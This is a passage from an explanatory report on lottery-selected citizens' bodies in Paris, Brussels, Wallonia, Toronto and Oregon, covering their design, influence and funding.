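The assembly's legal position may also have changed. In July the council was due to adopt new rules of procedure for its six-year term, according to Ville de Paris' *Suivez en direct le Conseil de Paris de juillet 2026* (2026). The assembly's right to submit a resolution came from Article 15 of the old rules, and the new majority could have changed or removed it. Even if the new rules keep this right, the assembly can't use it until the city holds another lottery.

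## What changes when legislators and citizens deliberate together in Brussels?

In the deliberative committees of the Brussels parliaments, politicians take part from the first evening, whereas in Paris they joined the drafting after the citizens had finished their recommendations. The 15 legislators and 45 residents hear the same experts, talk in small groups and write recommendations together. The legislators then return to the standing committee that handles the subject, which has to follow up on the recommendations. Supporters expect politicians to defend a text they helped to write, but critics worry that it will mostly reflect the politicians' views.

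The idea came from Ecolo, the French-speaking green party, whose legislator Magali Plovie proposed it in 2017. Ecolo was then in opposition, and she could not get a majority. Ecolo entered the regional government after the 2019 election, and that December the regional parliament changed its rules of procedure by 60 votes to none, with 25 abstentions, according to Cimerman (2023), in *Elevating Citizens’ Voices*. The ratio of politicians to citizens drew heavily on Ireland's Constitutional Convention, in which 33 politicians worked with 66 citizens.

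The city's French speakers have a smaller parliament of their own, which adopted nearly the same rules that month for committees of 12 legislators and 36 citizens. Aerts and Grandjean (2025), in *L’institutionnalisation (in)achevée du tirage au sort en Belgique*, count six committees in Brussels since April 2021. The first five dealt with 5G mobile networks, homelessness, the role of citizens in a crisis, biodiversity and work-linked training.

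### From 10,000 letters to a day of voting

A committee can start from a legislator's proposal or from one signed by 1,000 residents. Parliament then holds the usual two-stage lottery, with language among the quotas. It writes to 10,000 residents of any nationality aged 16 or over, and between 7 and 12 per cent accept.

The letter is in French and Dutch, with translations online in Arabic, English, German, Italian and Spanish. People who speak neither French nor Dutch can bring someone to interpret, and parliament pays the interpreter the same daily fee as a member, which was €73 in early 2023 according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Deliberative Committees* (2023). Parents also get free childcare.

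The legislators come from the standing committee responsible for the topic, so they usually know the subject and each other much better than the residents do.

The biodiversity committee of 2022 followed a typical schedule. Members met on a Thursday evening in late April to learn how the process worked, and spent that Saturday with experts. Two weeks later they spent a weekend drafting proposals, mostly in small groups. They debated and voted on the proposals the following Saturday, and presented their report on 31 May.

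The small groups of seven or eight members meet in private with outside facilitators. Legislators make up a quarter of the committee, so a typical group has two of them. A support committee chooses the experts and checks that everyone can take part in the debate. It consists of four specialists in public participation, two experts on the topic and two parliamentary officials.

According to Sautter and Reuchamps in *The Belgian experiments of deliberative democracy*, early committees made 43 recommendations on 5G and 97 on homelessness. Parliament has since capped the number at 30. On the biodiversity committee's schedule, 30 recommendations would still leave only about 15 minutes for each on the final Saturday, including time for amendments and lunch.

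### Whose vote counts

Citizens and legislators vote separately on each proposal. The citizens' ballot is secret and advisory. The legislators vote publicly, and a proposal becomes a recommendation only if a majority of them supports it. With everyone present, eight legislators could reject a proposal that all 45 citizens support, or adopt one that all 45 oppose.

Picard and Van Vyve (2023), two lawyers who advised the French-speaking parliament, quote the rule for disagreements between citizens and legislators. When more than half of the citizens present take one side and most of the legislators vote the other way or abstain, those legislators are "invited" to explain their votes, but they don't have to. The rule doesn't apply if only seven of the 15 legislators vote against or abstain on a proposal that the citizens support.

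The later duty to respond is stricter. Within six months, or nine if the subject concerns several standing committees, parliament and the government must each explain in writing why they accepted or rejected each recommendation. At a follow-up session, legislators and ministers go through the recommendations one by one. The citizens discuss the answers among themselves, then tell the meeting what they are unhappy with.

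In Brussels, the duty to respond covers only recommendations that the legislators on the committee have approved. In Ostbelgien, citizens alone decide what goes into a panel's report, so parliament has to answer even proposals that no politician supports. Brussels legislators can vote such a proposal down without having to explain why to the citizens.

The French-speaking parliament has looked into giving citizens an equal vote, but it faces the same constitutional limit that kept Ostbelgien's recommendations from being binding. In its opinion on the Walloon proposal, the Council of State treated even a legal duty to debate citizens' recommendations as giving citizens a share of legislative power.

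Picard and Van Vyve see a way around this. If the duty to debate exists only in parliament's own rules of procedure, parliament has imposed it on itself and can withdraw it. The citizens would then have no power over parliament, so they could vote as equals without a constitutional amendment. But they could not force parliament to keep following up, although Picard and Van Vyve think a court might hold the authorities liable for breaking their own commitment. The two lawyers also argue that the existing system needs a decree to cover the lottery and the fees, because a parliament's internal rules can't give rights to outsiders.

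In late 2025 Aerts and Grandjean still described the citizens' vote as advisory. The federal Chamber of Representatives has rules for mixed committees that would give citizens more power, but it has never convened one. Under those rules, a recommendation needs a majority of the citizens as well as a majority of the legislators.

### What participants thought

Citizens and legislators fill in a questionnaire when a committee finishes its work, and the published results are very favourable. Cimerman reports that 82 per cent of citizens understood the political system better afterwards, 68 per cent had become more interested in politics and 95 per cent would take part again. Among legislators, 95 per cent thought it very good to add citizens to the process. The Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that 97 per cent of all participants found that people debated respectfully and paid attention to everyone's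 opinion.

Neither publication gives the number of people who answered. The five committees held by then had 69 seats for legislators, so three dissatisfied legislators would be enough to move a result by four percentage points. Both publications also give a figure of 95 per cent for legislators, but with different meanings. In the Bertelsmann Stiftung's version, it is the share who said citizens had contributed to effective and constructive discussions. Cimerman calls the survey independent, but two of the Bertelsmann paper's three authors worked for the French-speaking parliament, which organised two of the committees.

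Cimerman reports that 72 per cent of citizens thought it was positive to have legislators as members, which means more than a quarter did not say so.

The Brussels parliament identified the same weakness in its own account of the committees, published in November 2022 as the OECD's *Deliberative Committees (Commissions délibératives)*. Evaluations had found two major problems. The first was that citizens had trouble understanding parts of the process, which the organisers largely solved with citizen-only preparatory sessions and more small-group work. The second was the role of the legislators, a problem parliament acknowledged it had not solved. Organisers have little reason to invent such a failing, so the admission is stronger evidence than their satisfaction scores.

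### Ownership or control?

For *Fusing representative and deliberative democracy* (2023), Simon and Vrydagh observed the committees and interviewed eight legislators and six officials, practitioners and other specialists, but no citizens. None of the interviewees called the committees a failure, and legislators said they valued talking to residents outside an election campaign.

The legislators knew more about the topics and had more practice in debate, which gave some of them disproportionate influence. Many legislators were unsure whether to lead the discussion or listen. Simon and Vrydagh concluded that it was unclear how far the recommendations were the citizens' own ideas. This is the judgement of informed observers, as they give no figures for speaking time.

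Cooperation weakened further at the final vote. Legislators voted along party lines and argued at length about wording, which bored the citizens. Parliament has since tried to get legislators to state their reservations during small-group work and has set aside time to discuss amendments before the vote.

The most serious attempt to steer a committee took place outside its meetings. Citizens on the biodiversity committee proposed protecting the Friche Josaphat, a natural site in Brussels whose future was politically sensitive. Legislators from the Socialist Party pressed the head of the facilitation team to tell participants that no recommendation could mention the site. The attempt failed only because the facilitators refused, even though they are contractors hired by the parliament and their contracts come up for renewal every two years. A panel made up only of citizens could face similar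 pressure, though politicians would have fewer chances to learn its plans before it finished.

The case for accepting these risks is that legislators who take part in the group will later push for its recommendations. They have heard the evidence, they know why the group chose its wording, and they sit on the committee that handles the follow-up. The Bertelsmann Stiftung states that their involvement has definitely made recommendations more likely to succeed, but it offers no comparison with panels made up only of citizens.

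Adoption rates can't settle the matter either, because one would expect a high rate whether legislators had taken up the citizens' ideas or had led the citizens towards things the government already planned to do. It would help to have citizens write down their proposals before the legislators arrive, then compare these with the final list.

Politicians can also use a committee to share the blame for a decision. Critics in the media and other parties accused Ecolo of doing this with 5G, which was unpopular with its voters.

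It is unclear whether experience has won legislators over. Cimerman reports that several former sceptics became supporters. But Rangoni (2024) interviewed twelve French-speaking Brussels legislators between October 2023 and February 2024, and asks why politicians' views of participation have not changed, and may even have become more distrustful, as these bodies became established. Twelve interviews is a small number, but by then legislators had seen more of the committees at work.

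The surveys and interviews give much stronger evidence that the committees improve relations between politicians and residents than that they produce ambitious proposals that look beyond the next election. In the interview *An incredible instrument*, Plovie says that such proposals were the first aim, and that restoring dialogue between the two groups turned out to be another benefit.

### Wallonia's only committee

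Wallonia's parliament adopted the Brussels model in October 2020. Its opposition had preferred a separate citizens' body like Ostbelgien's, partly because it feared that legislators would have too much power in a mixed committee. The majority replied that Wallonia was too large for the Ostbelgien system and that long journeys would make people drop out. Some of its members added that legislators who had worked alongside citizens would feel more committed to the results. According to Sautter and Reuchamps, the opposition then voted for the majority's plan because it thought any improvement was better than none. (Reuchamps helped to design the committees in Brussels and later advised the Walloon ones.)

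The first Walloon committee did not meet until the winter of 2023–24. Only Belgians aged 18 or over could take part, a narrower rule than in Brussels. Parliament invited 3,000 people, and the Parlement wallon's *Rapport final du comité d'accompagnement* recommended inviting more next time to make the group more diverse. Ten legislators and 30 citizens spent five days considering how to involve Walloons in decisions permanently, with Ostbelgien as one of the examples.

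That April, all the legislators who had taken part supported the recommendations in parliament. Two consultants from the firm that facilitated the committee wrote in Democracy Technologies that they found it hard to imagine this happening if the legislators had not taken part. The committee's chair, Marie-Martine Schyns, promised that its members would be "the guardians of the recommendations" wherever they ended up after the coming election.

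The June 2024 election produced a new majority, and Aerts and Grandjean found that nothing further came of the committee's work. Parliament had adopted a report in April on the measures needed. When a legislator asked in September what the government would do about them, the new minister-president expressed surprise at the question and answered that this was parliament's responsibility. Parliament had no obligation to act, because under the Walloon guidelines neither the standing committee nor the full parliament has to take up a committee's recommendations. (Grandjean was himself on the support committee, so this is partly an insider's account.)

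Supporters of mixing legislators and citizens were right that the legislators would defend what they had helped write. But this commitment was personal and did not bind the people who took over after the election.

### Brussels starts again

Brussels stopped holding committees before the same election, as its rules required. Coalition talks then lasted so long that the region had no full government until parliament elected new ministers on 14 February 2026 (The Brussels Times, *Brussels ministers elected by new Parliament*, 2026). Parliament runs the committees, so it could restart them without waiting for a government.

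The search for a new support committee began in July 2025 with the Parlement francophone bruxellois' *Appel à candidatures pour le comité d’accompagnement des commissions délibératives* (2025). One of the committee's four participation specialists could now be a former citizen member of a deliberative body. In November, the Brussels Parliament's leadership accepted two proposals from residents, on cleanliness and on mobility, according to G1000's *Brussels Parliament Approves Citizens’ Panels on Cleanliness and Mobility*.

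Only the first went ahead. The Brussels Times' *Parliament will ask citizens to examine how to clean up Brussels* (2026) attributes this mainly to the lack of a proper regional budget, and partly to earlier citizens' panels having already discussed mobility. A committee costs roughly €100,000 to €120,000.

Parliament approved the cleanliness committee with only the two members of the N-VA, a Flemish nationalist party, voting against. Support for the committees had therefore survived the election much better than in Wallonia. The committee was scheduled to meet over four or five days in early 2026. If it finished by June, parliament's written answers are due between December 2026 and March 2027.

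## Can a lottery-selected panel advise on a steady flow of technical decisions?

The Toronto Planning Review Panel, a group of residents who advised the city's planning staff, usually dealt with two unrelated subjects in a one-day meeting every couple of months, whereas a Brussels committee spends four or five days on one subject. Between 2016 and 2019, the panel's subjects included street design, townhouses, ravines, recreation centres and housing policy. Records of its meetings suggest that residents with some training can give sensible advice on subjects like these, but there is much less evidence that their advice changed what the city did.

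### Recruitment and training

In September 2015 Toronto wrote to 12,000 randomly chosen households. More than 500 people volunteered and a second draw filled 28 seats, according to the city's *Summary of Results from the Toronto Planning Review Panel Meeting* (2017), which covers the meeting of April 2016. The draw matched the city's population on district, age, gender, visible-minority status and whether people owned or rented their home, and guaranteed a place for at least one Aboriginal resident. About 4 per cent of the letters produced a volunteer, a much lower rate than in Ostbelgien's first draw.

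The time commitment may have put people off. The *Civic Lottery Invitation Package* from MASS LBP, the private firm the city hired to run the lottery and the meetings, reproduces the letter and its conditions. Volunteers had to be free on four named Saturdays that autumn and on at least ten of twelve more over the following two years. The city covered travel, lunch and care for children or elderly relatives but, unlike Ostbelgien, Paris and Brussels, paid no fee. Meetings were in English without interpreters. Members didn't have to be Canadian citizens, but anyone who worked on Saturdays or spoke little English would have struggled to take part, and the quotas didn't correct for that.

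Members spent the four autumn Saturdays in training. Seventeen speakers explained how city planning works and how Toronto's economy, housing, transport and parks were changing. The city's records list 40 hours of training per member, but the timetable in the invitation adds up to only 26. Reading at home might account for the difference. If the twelve later meetings lasted the advertised five hours each, training took up 30 to 40 per cent of members' total time. That would be hard to justify for a single report, but the panel could use the training on as many as 24 topics.

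Nobody seems to have tested what members knew before and after. The best sign of learning is in the City of Toronto's summary of the May 2016 meeting, where members discussed "Section 37" funds, which developers contribute towards public amenities. Members understood that the money was meant to meet the extra demand created by new buildings, but some argued that more of it should go to the neighbourhoods with the greatest need, even if little was being built there. This is an informed objection to a fairly obscure rule, although support staff drafted the summary and may have tidied up the argument. One member was an architect and developer, so not all of the panel's expertise came from the training.

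### Who controlled the meetings

Participedia, a crowdsourced encyclopedia of public participation, has the fullest description of a typical day, though its entry carries a notice that it lacks citations. Members sat at tables of six to eight, each with a facilitator. They heard presentations, asked questions, worked out their advice at the tables, then compared it as a whole group. Afterwards, support staff wrote a summary and sent it to every member to correct and approve.

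Members could add their own signed comments. After the April 2016 meeting, one member complained at length that the new downtown plan didn't make clear whose interests it served. The city published the complaint with the panel's advice, so the summaries didn't record only what members agreed on.

The planning division controlled most of the preparation for the panel's discussions. It picked the topics, with some input from members, and invited the speakers. The panel's coordinator, Daniel Fusca, worked in the chief planner's office, and in April 2016 he briefed members on the downtown plan before they discussed it. In Ostbelgien, by contrast, the permanent secretary takes instructions from the Citizens' Council.

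Speakers from outside the city government provided some balance. When staff presented draft street design guidelines, members also heard from a walking and cycling specialist and an accessibility expert. At the May meeting, a father and son described living in a downtown high-rise, and the panel member who was a developer gave a prepared talk on a study of how high-rises could suit families better. Such knowledge is useful to a lay panel, but this member had worked for years in the industry that the study might affect. Ostbelgien's council could have excluded such a member from a panel on that topic.

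Staff also wrote the questions. In May 2016 they asked whether their list covered the most important needs for the city's recreation facilities. Many members objected in the summary that it made little sense to discuss the buildings without the programmes that run in them, but they still endorsed the four needs on the list. A panel that can't set its own agenda can object to a question, but these members did so after the day's subject was fixed.

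Some sessions were closer to user testing than to policy advice. Staff asked the panel whether 16 fictional residents, invented for public consultation on the downtown plan, were believable. Members advised the street-design team to use fewer acronyms and more before-and-after photographs. The city also consulted the panel on redesigning the signs that notify neighbours of applications for minor exceptions to planning rules. *Committee of Adjustment Applications Analyses and Service Improvements*, by the Federation of North Toronto Residents' Associations (FoNTRA), called the new sign useful. People outside the planning profession are well placed to do this work because they notice confusing details that planners have become used to.

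The panel did not review individual development applications. According to the City of Toronto, the planning division handled over 3,800 in 2013, which would have been far too many for the panel. This also kept the panel out of disputes over particular buildings, where pressure from developers and neighbours is likely to be strongest, so its record shows little about how a lottery-selected body would cope with that pressure.

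### One housing file, from the meeting to the council

In July 2019 Toronto's elected city council asked planners how to allow more duplexes, townhouses and small apartment buildings in low-rise neighbourhoods. Planners call these the "missing middle" because they fall between detached houses and towers. The neighbourhoods covered about 35 per cent of the city's land, and the rules allowed only detached houses on roughly 70 per cent of that area. The council told staff to consult registered community associations. Staff decided to consult the panel too, to get a view from across the city.

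By this time the panel had 32 members, and Gregg Lintern had replaced its founder, Jennifer Keesmaat, as chief planner. At the meeting on 7 December 2019, Lintern explained the council's request, the existing rules and how much of the city they reserved for detached houses. Staff were still at an early stage and had not settled on a proposal.

Members split into four groups, each assigned one district of the city. Each group had to recommend a mix of detached houses and "missing middle" homes for its district, explain its choice, and suggest what the city should do about any harmful side effects.

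The City of Toronto's *Summary of Advice from the Planning Review Panel* (2019) records that most members favoured a roughly even split. They leaned towards two thirds "missing middle" for Scarborough and for the Toronto and East York district. They argued that this would increase the supply of homes and let people on different incomes live in more parts of the city. A few members wanted to leave the mix largely as it was because they thought detached houses were better for families and gave neighbourhoods their character.

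The majority also attached conditions. They wanted design guidelines so that new buildings would fit in, and better services and infrastructure for a larger population. Several members worried about property values, and a few suggested that the city publish research on them. Several others pointed out that small apartment buildings without lifts would shut out people with physical disabilities.

Asking for a ratio was a good way to make members face a trade-off, but the numbers only roughly indicate what they wanted. The groups reached them in part of a day, and Lintern is the only speaker in the record. Hearing from a residents' association opposed to the change, or a builder who doubted that small apartment blocks would be profitable, might have changed their answers.

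City of Toronto staff reported back to the council in *Expanding Housing Options in Neighbourhoods* (2020). Their account of the panel's advice is fair but vaguer than the original. According to the panel's executive summary, most members wanted "closer to a 50/50 split", but staff wrote that they wanted "more balance". Staff also left out the point about disability. They attached the panel's full summary, where councillors could have found both details. In the report's section on the panel, staff didn't specify which of its suggestions they accepted.

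The City of Toronto's covering report, which has the same title, says that feedback from all the consultations "informed" the proposed programme of work, which included allowing duplexes and triplexes in areas zoned for detached houses, generally within existing limits on height and density. The programme fits the panel's advice well, but it also fits what the council had asked for five months before the panel met, so the match is weak evidence that the panel influenced it.

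The panel may have mattered more as a counterweight to community associations. Staff surveyed 101 associations, of which 48 per cent supported more housing options and 40 per cent opposed them. In a door-to-door survey in one part of the city, 86 per cent of 199 respondents were in favour. The panel gave staff the views of people from across the city who had heard the issue explained and discussed it. This could have reassured councillors who were hearing mostly from associations, though there is no direct evidence that it did. The city council endorsed the programme on 28 July 2020, according to the City of Toronto.

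### A slower file on townhouses

After its training, the panel first considered draft design guidelines for townhouses and low-rise apartments, which staff presented on 23 January 2016. The panel's response, in the City of Toronto's *Townhouse and Low-Rise Apartment Guidelines*, lists 14 things that members supported, from soundproofing and storage to better outdoor lighting and room for pets, but doesn't rank them. For example, members wanted both plenty of parking and a minimum amount of greenery, which may compete for the same land. Advice like this lets staff choose the parts they prefer, whereas on the housing question members had to commit themselves.

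Other groups had more chances to argue their case. Staff met the building industry's association five times between June 2015 and September 2016 and took the draft to a separate panel of design experts three times. The same record lists only one session with the Planning Review Panel.

Members of the panel supported making a percentage of homes fully accessible. A draft of the guidelines called for 5 per cent of homes on large sites to be barrier-free, and a planning consultancy objected that this would be onerous. In the City of Toronto's *Townhouse and Low-Rise Apartment Guidelines* (2017), a table of responses to comments, staff explain that they softened the wording because no city provision required such homes. The final version only encourages them. The panel's support was not enough to keep the 5 per cent as a requirement, but it may have helped to keep the figure in the text, since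 staff mention that several of those they consulted had raised the issue.

That table also shows that planners could answer outside advice line by line when they chose to, but they had no duty to do so for the panel. In the invitation, the city said only that it would publish the panel's input and refer to it in reports to the council. Planning staff weighed the panel's advice against the law, planning policy and other evidence before making their own recommendation. Unlike politicians in Ostbelgien, councillors who disagreed with the panel never had to explain why to its members.

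The council adopted the townhouse guidelines, with amendments, on 26 March 2018, according to the City of Toronto. By then the panel members who had discussed them in January 2016 had finished their two-year term. A standing panel can sometimes review a project again before its members leave. Staff brought the plan for recreation facilities to the panel in May 2016 and returned in November to report progress, so the same members could comment again.

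There doesn't seem to be an independent evaluation of the panel's influence. Participedia lists an evaluation that members did themselves in October 2016, with recommendations for the rest of their term. Members can judge whether the meetings were well run, but they can't easily tell what planners would have written without the panel's advice. To find that out, someone would have to compare drafts from before and after each meeting, across many files.

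### How the panel ended

The city does not appear to have announced when or why the panel stopped. Its last recorded meeting seems to be the housing discussion of 7 December 2019, around when its second term was due to end. In July 2020, staff still described it as a body that meets regularly, but they planned to use an outside facilitator and online workshops for further public engagement on housing, and gave the panel no new task. Chwalisz had found no third panel by 2021.

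The pandemic would have ruled out ordinary Saturday meetings from the spring of 2020 and may have interrupted plans for a new lottery, but it doesn't explain why the panel failed to return afterwards. Losing its founder doesn't fully explain this either, because the panel was still working under Lintern. Members had signed up for two years, and the invitation made no commitment to replace them when they left, so the city could end the panel by not sending another round of letters.

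## Can a small panel inform a whole electorate?

The Toronto panel advised planners, who could accept or reject its advice. Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review addresses voters instead. About two dozen voters chosen by lottery spend several days studying a proposed law on the ballot. They then write a short statement, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to every registered voter. The government has no duty to respond to the statement, because the voters decide on the law.

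Reading a statement from the review could change how people meant to vote, sometimes by a lot, but too few voters knew about the review. In 2010, the year with the most detailed evidence, fewer than half of likely voters had heard of it by the end of the campaign. The law never guaranteed it any public money, and the commission that runs it has not operated since 2016.

### The commission and its panels

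Oregonians can put a law or constitutional amendment on the ballot by collecting enough signatures, a process called an initiative. Healthy Democracy Oregon, a non-profit, tested citizen reviews of initiatives in 2008 and lobbied for a law to allow them. Legislators heard that voters needed an alternative to paid campaign messages. For the 2010 election, they authorised a trial, which the same non-profit ran. In 2011 they made the reviews permanent, by 36 votes to 22 in the House and 22 to 8 in the Senate, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission*.

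Under the Oregon Legislature's current *Chapter 250 — Initiative and Referendum*, an 11-member commission oversees the reviews. Six of its members have served on a panel, two have moderated one, and the governor appoints the other three. Former panel members therefore hold a majority, whereas in Toronto, city staff ran nearly everything.

The commission chooses which initiatives to review. It has to consider their cost, whether they would amend the constitution, and whether it has enough money for a review. It can't review measures that the legislature refers to voters, which outnumbered initiatives on the ballot 436 to 369 between 1902 and 2020, according to the Oregon Legislative Policy and Research Office's *Direct Democracy in Oregon* (2020).

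Each panel has 18 to 24 registered voters and must reflect the electorate by place of residence, party affiliation, voting history and age, in that order of priority. Including party makes sense because the panels write about contested ballot measures, and voters could easily dismiss a panel that leaned towards one party. Members receive a daily payment and meet for three to five consecutive days.

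The initiative's sponsors name two people to argue for it, and the commission names two to argue against. Both sides get equal time unless a majority of the panel decides otherwise. In Toronto's housing discussion, by contrast, the chief planner was the only recorded speaker.

### What goes into the statement

A panel can file three main texts of up to 250 words each. The key findings come first and must be impartial, and the panel can report how many members agreed with them. Arguments for and against the measure follow. In 2010 the members on each side wrote their own arguments. If a panel is unanimous, the other side's space carries a note that no panelist took that position.

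The law also allows a section on other policy considerations if three quarters of the panel support it. Advocates for each side can comment on the drafts, but the panel decides whether to change anything. The state prints a notice that the statement is not an official position.

The first panel, in August 2010, studied Measure 73, an initiative that set minimum sentences of 25 years for repeat offenders convicted of certain sex crimes and 90 days for a third drunk-driving offence. Most of the 24 members arrived undecided, and by the end of the week only three supported the measure. One key finding was that mandatory minimum sentences had not proved to be a significant deterrent.

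A large majority of the panel also wanted to warn voters that the measure combined two separate issues. Organisers told them that the trial law did not allow comments for or against the measure in the section where they wanted to put the warning. The members were upset, and used the section to describe how they had worked instead. Under the permanent law, a panel could probably make the same point as a policy consideration.

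### How many voters saw it?

Most of what is known about the 2010 reviews comes from *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature* (Gastil and Knobloch, 2021). Public research money and a university paid for the evaluation, but Gastil had proposed a similar process in a book in 2000. The evaluation team phoned a new sample of about 200 voters each week for the last nine weeks of the campaign. Before the pamphlet arrived, 20 to 25 per cent had heard of the review, and by the final week 42 per cent had.

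Awareness hardly varied with party, income or education, but it did vary with age. Among people who had already voted, 65 per cent of those aged 40 or under knew of the review, compared with 27 per cent of those over 60.

It is harder to tell how many people read the statements. Of those who had already voted, 87 per cent said they had used the pamphlet, and three quarters of them said they had read the statement on Measure 73. These answers imply that about 65 per cent of voters read it, far more than had heard of the review. Some people may have read the page without noticing where it came from, but others probably exaggerated. Gastil and Knobloch's estimate was much lower. They concluded that 20 per cent of voters read the statement thoroughly and another 20 per cent partly considered it.

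Those who did read the statements seem to have taken them seriously. In a separate online survey, people recalled spending an average of 11 minutes on a statement and three to six minutes on each of the pamphlet's other sections. Among readers surveyed by phone, 44 per cent said the Measure 73 statement had made them consider something new. About 30 per cent said the same of the statement on Measure 74, a medical marijuana initiative that a second panel reviewed.

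Voters who already knew a lot about politics got more out of the statements. About 58 per cent of them said a statement had made them reconsider something, compared with 37 per cent of readers who knew little. One might have expected a one-page summary written by ordinary voters to narrow that gap.

### What happened when researchers assigned the reading

The best evidence on votes comes from an experiment within the online survey. In the last two weeks of the campaign, Gastil and Knobloch took people who had neither voted nor read the pamphlet and randomly divided them into four groups. Each group saw something different before answering a question about Measure 73.

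| What respondents saw | Ready to say yes or no | Yes, among those who were ready |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 56% | 69% |
| A letter introducing the pamphlet | About 56% | 66% |
| The official summary and cost estimate | 74% | 66% |
| The panel's statement | 45% | 40% |

Support was at least 26 percentage points lower among people who saw the statement. What each person saw was assigned at random, so the statement probably caused the difference. It had the most effect on people who had been undecided in August. Of the undecided people who read it and then made a choice, 78 per cent opposed the measure, compared with 47 per cent in the other groups. Most people who had supported the measure in August still supported it after reading the statement.

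The experiment had enough participants to show a real drop, but not to measure its size precisely. There were 431 in total, with at least 105 in each group. If that total includes people who were still undecided, as the similar group sizes suggest, the 40 per cent figure comes from only about 50 people.

The statement also reduced the number of people ready to choose, whereas the official summary increased it. Someone who has just read good arguments on both sides may reasonably want more time, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But the experiment recorded people's intentions immediately after reading, and doesn't show how many kept to them when they voted.

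Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues (2018) later reported in the journal article *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* that the experiment also changed what voters knew about the issue and how they weighed competing values. Researchers quoted in Philanthropy Northwest's *Bright Spot in Oregon* found gains in voters' knowledge in 2010, 2012 and 2014, mainly through survey experiments.

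### What surveys of readers add

People in the phone survey had chosen whether to read a statement. Gastil and Knobloch compared pamphlet users who had read one with those who hadn't, adjusting for age, gender, income, education, political knowledge and relevant values. On Measure 73, readers were more likely to accept claims from both sides. For example, before any adjustment, 61 per cent of non-readers rejected the claim that longer mandatory sentences have little or no deterrent effect, compared with 41 per cent of readers.

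Readers were also much less likely to support either measure. On Measure 73, their odds of voting yes were about a fifth of non-readers' odds (odds ratio 0.22, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.89). On Measure 74, the odds ratio was 0.17 (0.04 to 0.56). Each estimate used fewer than 120 voters, so the true association could be very large or, for Measure 73, quite small.

These results can't show that reading caused the difference. Voters who already doubted a measure may have been more likely to look for a neutral account of it, and the adjustments would only partly correct for this. A causal effect is more believable for Measure 73, because the experiment found a difference in the same direction, but Measure 74 had no such experiment.

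The Measure 74 results are also odd. Readers of the panel's statement were less likely to vote for the measure, even though a small majority of the panel supported it and the beliefs more common among readers all favoured it, including that it would pay for itself. Gastil and Knobloch suggest that the facts people remember weeks later may not be the ones that decided their vote. It's also possible that sceptical voters were more likely to read the statement. The 2018 article describes the phone survey's findings as mixed.

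Voters went against the majority of both panels, passing Measure 73 with 57 per cent of the vote and rejecting Measure 74, which got 44 per cent. Gastil and Knobloch estimate that 66 per cent of voters who were unaware of the statement supported Measure 73, compared with 35 per cent of those who read it thoroughly. If everyone had voted like the unaware group, the measure's share would have been about nine points higher. The same calculation for Measure 74 gives a difference of about three points. Even if the statements caused the whole gap, as both figures assume, they did not change either result.

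### Can voters trust two dozen strangers?

A panel's mistake would reach every registered voter, in a booklet that people trust because the state publishes it. Gastil and Knobloch found no factual errors in the 2010 statements, but their own team had helped check the drafts, along with the non-profit's staff and panel members from the opposing side. These checks caught several inaccuracies, including one large numerical error. The finding is therefore better evidence of what a panel can produce with good fact-checkers than of what two dozen voters would produce alone.

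The members could also be careful without help. Advocates for Measure 73 told the panel that every dollar spent on prison saved four dollars. The three members writing the case in favour wanted to use the figure, but nobody had given them evidence for it, and another estimate they had seen was only $1.03. They left it out, although it would have been one of their best arguments.

Time pressure was a problem on the last day, and one member reported feeling compelled to agree to conclusions that were weaker than they should have been. Readers of the Measure 74 statement were more likely to believe that current law forced many patients to buy marijuana on the black market, which the evaluators thought was a modest exaggeration.

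The 2010 surveys give little sign that voters skipped the arguments and copied the panel's vote, which is another worry about panels. Even in the final week, more than half of those who had read a statement did not know which side the panel had taken, and most people said the panel's position made no difference to them. Copying also couldn't explain the Measure 74 result, because readers of that statement moved away from the panel majority's position.

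The objection about low readership is harder to answer. Gastil and Knobloch argue that a statement could still decide a close contest, which is reasonable given the size of the effect in the experiment. They also argue that more people would read the statements as the review became familiar, but that depends on voters finding one in the pamphlet election after election, and Oregon stopped providing the statements.

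### A permanent law with no budget

The 2011 law allowed the commission to raise money but gave it no funding. The commission may accept donations from public or private sources, but not from political committees or from company or union treasuries. The ban protects the panels from the groups that fight initiative campaigns. It also excludes many of the organisations with the most money to spend on ballot measures, and leaves the commission dependent on charitable foundations and individuals.

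In practice the commission depended on one organisation, Healthy Democracy, a non-profit that had lobbied for the system. According to a record of the Oregon Legislature, Healthy Democracy gave the commission $100,000 on 31 July 2012 and another $15,000 a week later. It also ran the commission's two reviews that August under contract, so it was funding the public body meant to supervise its work. There is no sign that it abused this position, but the commission could hardly have dismissed it and carried on. The legislature noted in a 2013 budget review how much the commission relied on the non-profit's fundraising.

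Four months before each general election, the commission has to decide whether it has enough money for its work, including printing the statements. If it doesn't, the law forbids it to carry out any of its functions for that election, so it can't run a smaller or cheaper review instead.

This soon became normal. The Oregon Legislative Fiscal Office's *Review of Semi-Independent Agency Reports* (2025) describes the commission as "nonoperational" for lack of funding since the 2015–17 budget period, and elsewhere says it stopped in 2016. The Oregon Legislative Policy and Research Office confirms that there was no statewide review in 2018 or 2020. The commission was still inactive in 2022 and 2024, when voters faced four and five statewide measures, by the count in Maldonado's *Nearly every proposed Oregon initiative won’t make it onto the November ballot* (2026). In 2019, Chwalisz described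 the review as an official part of Oregon's elections, which was true in law, but the panels had already stopped.

The 2012 donations came to less than $60,000 per review, roughly half the cost of one Brussels committee. Most other state agencies with the same semi-independent status can charge someone for what they do. The boards for architects and massage therapists collect licence fees, and the wine board receives a charge on grapes. A citizens' statement benefits voters in general, so the commission has no obvious group to bill, and taxes would be the natural way to pay for it.

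Oregon legislators have considered both funding the commission and abolishing it. The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 755* (2019) would have created an endowment and let the commission spend the interest. A 2023 bill would have eliminated the commission as part of a broader loosening of the rules on ballot measures. In 2025 the commission still existed but still had no money.

The commission had nothing to review in 2026 either. Of 88 potential initiatives, only a ban on most killing of animals came close to qualifying, according to News From The States' *Are we letting Oregon’s initiative process become playground political weirdness* (2026). The proposal did not get enough signatures, which left Oregon without an initiative on the ballot for the first time since 1966. The pamphlet manual that the Oregon Secretary of State (2026) issued that August still has a section for the commission's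 statements. The next regular opportunity for a review is the November 2028 general election, if donors provide enough money by that July.

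## What protects a standing body when the government changes?

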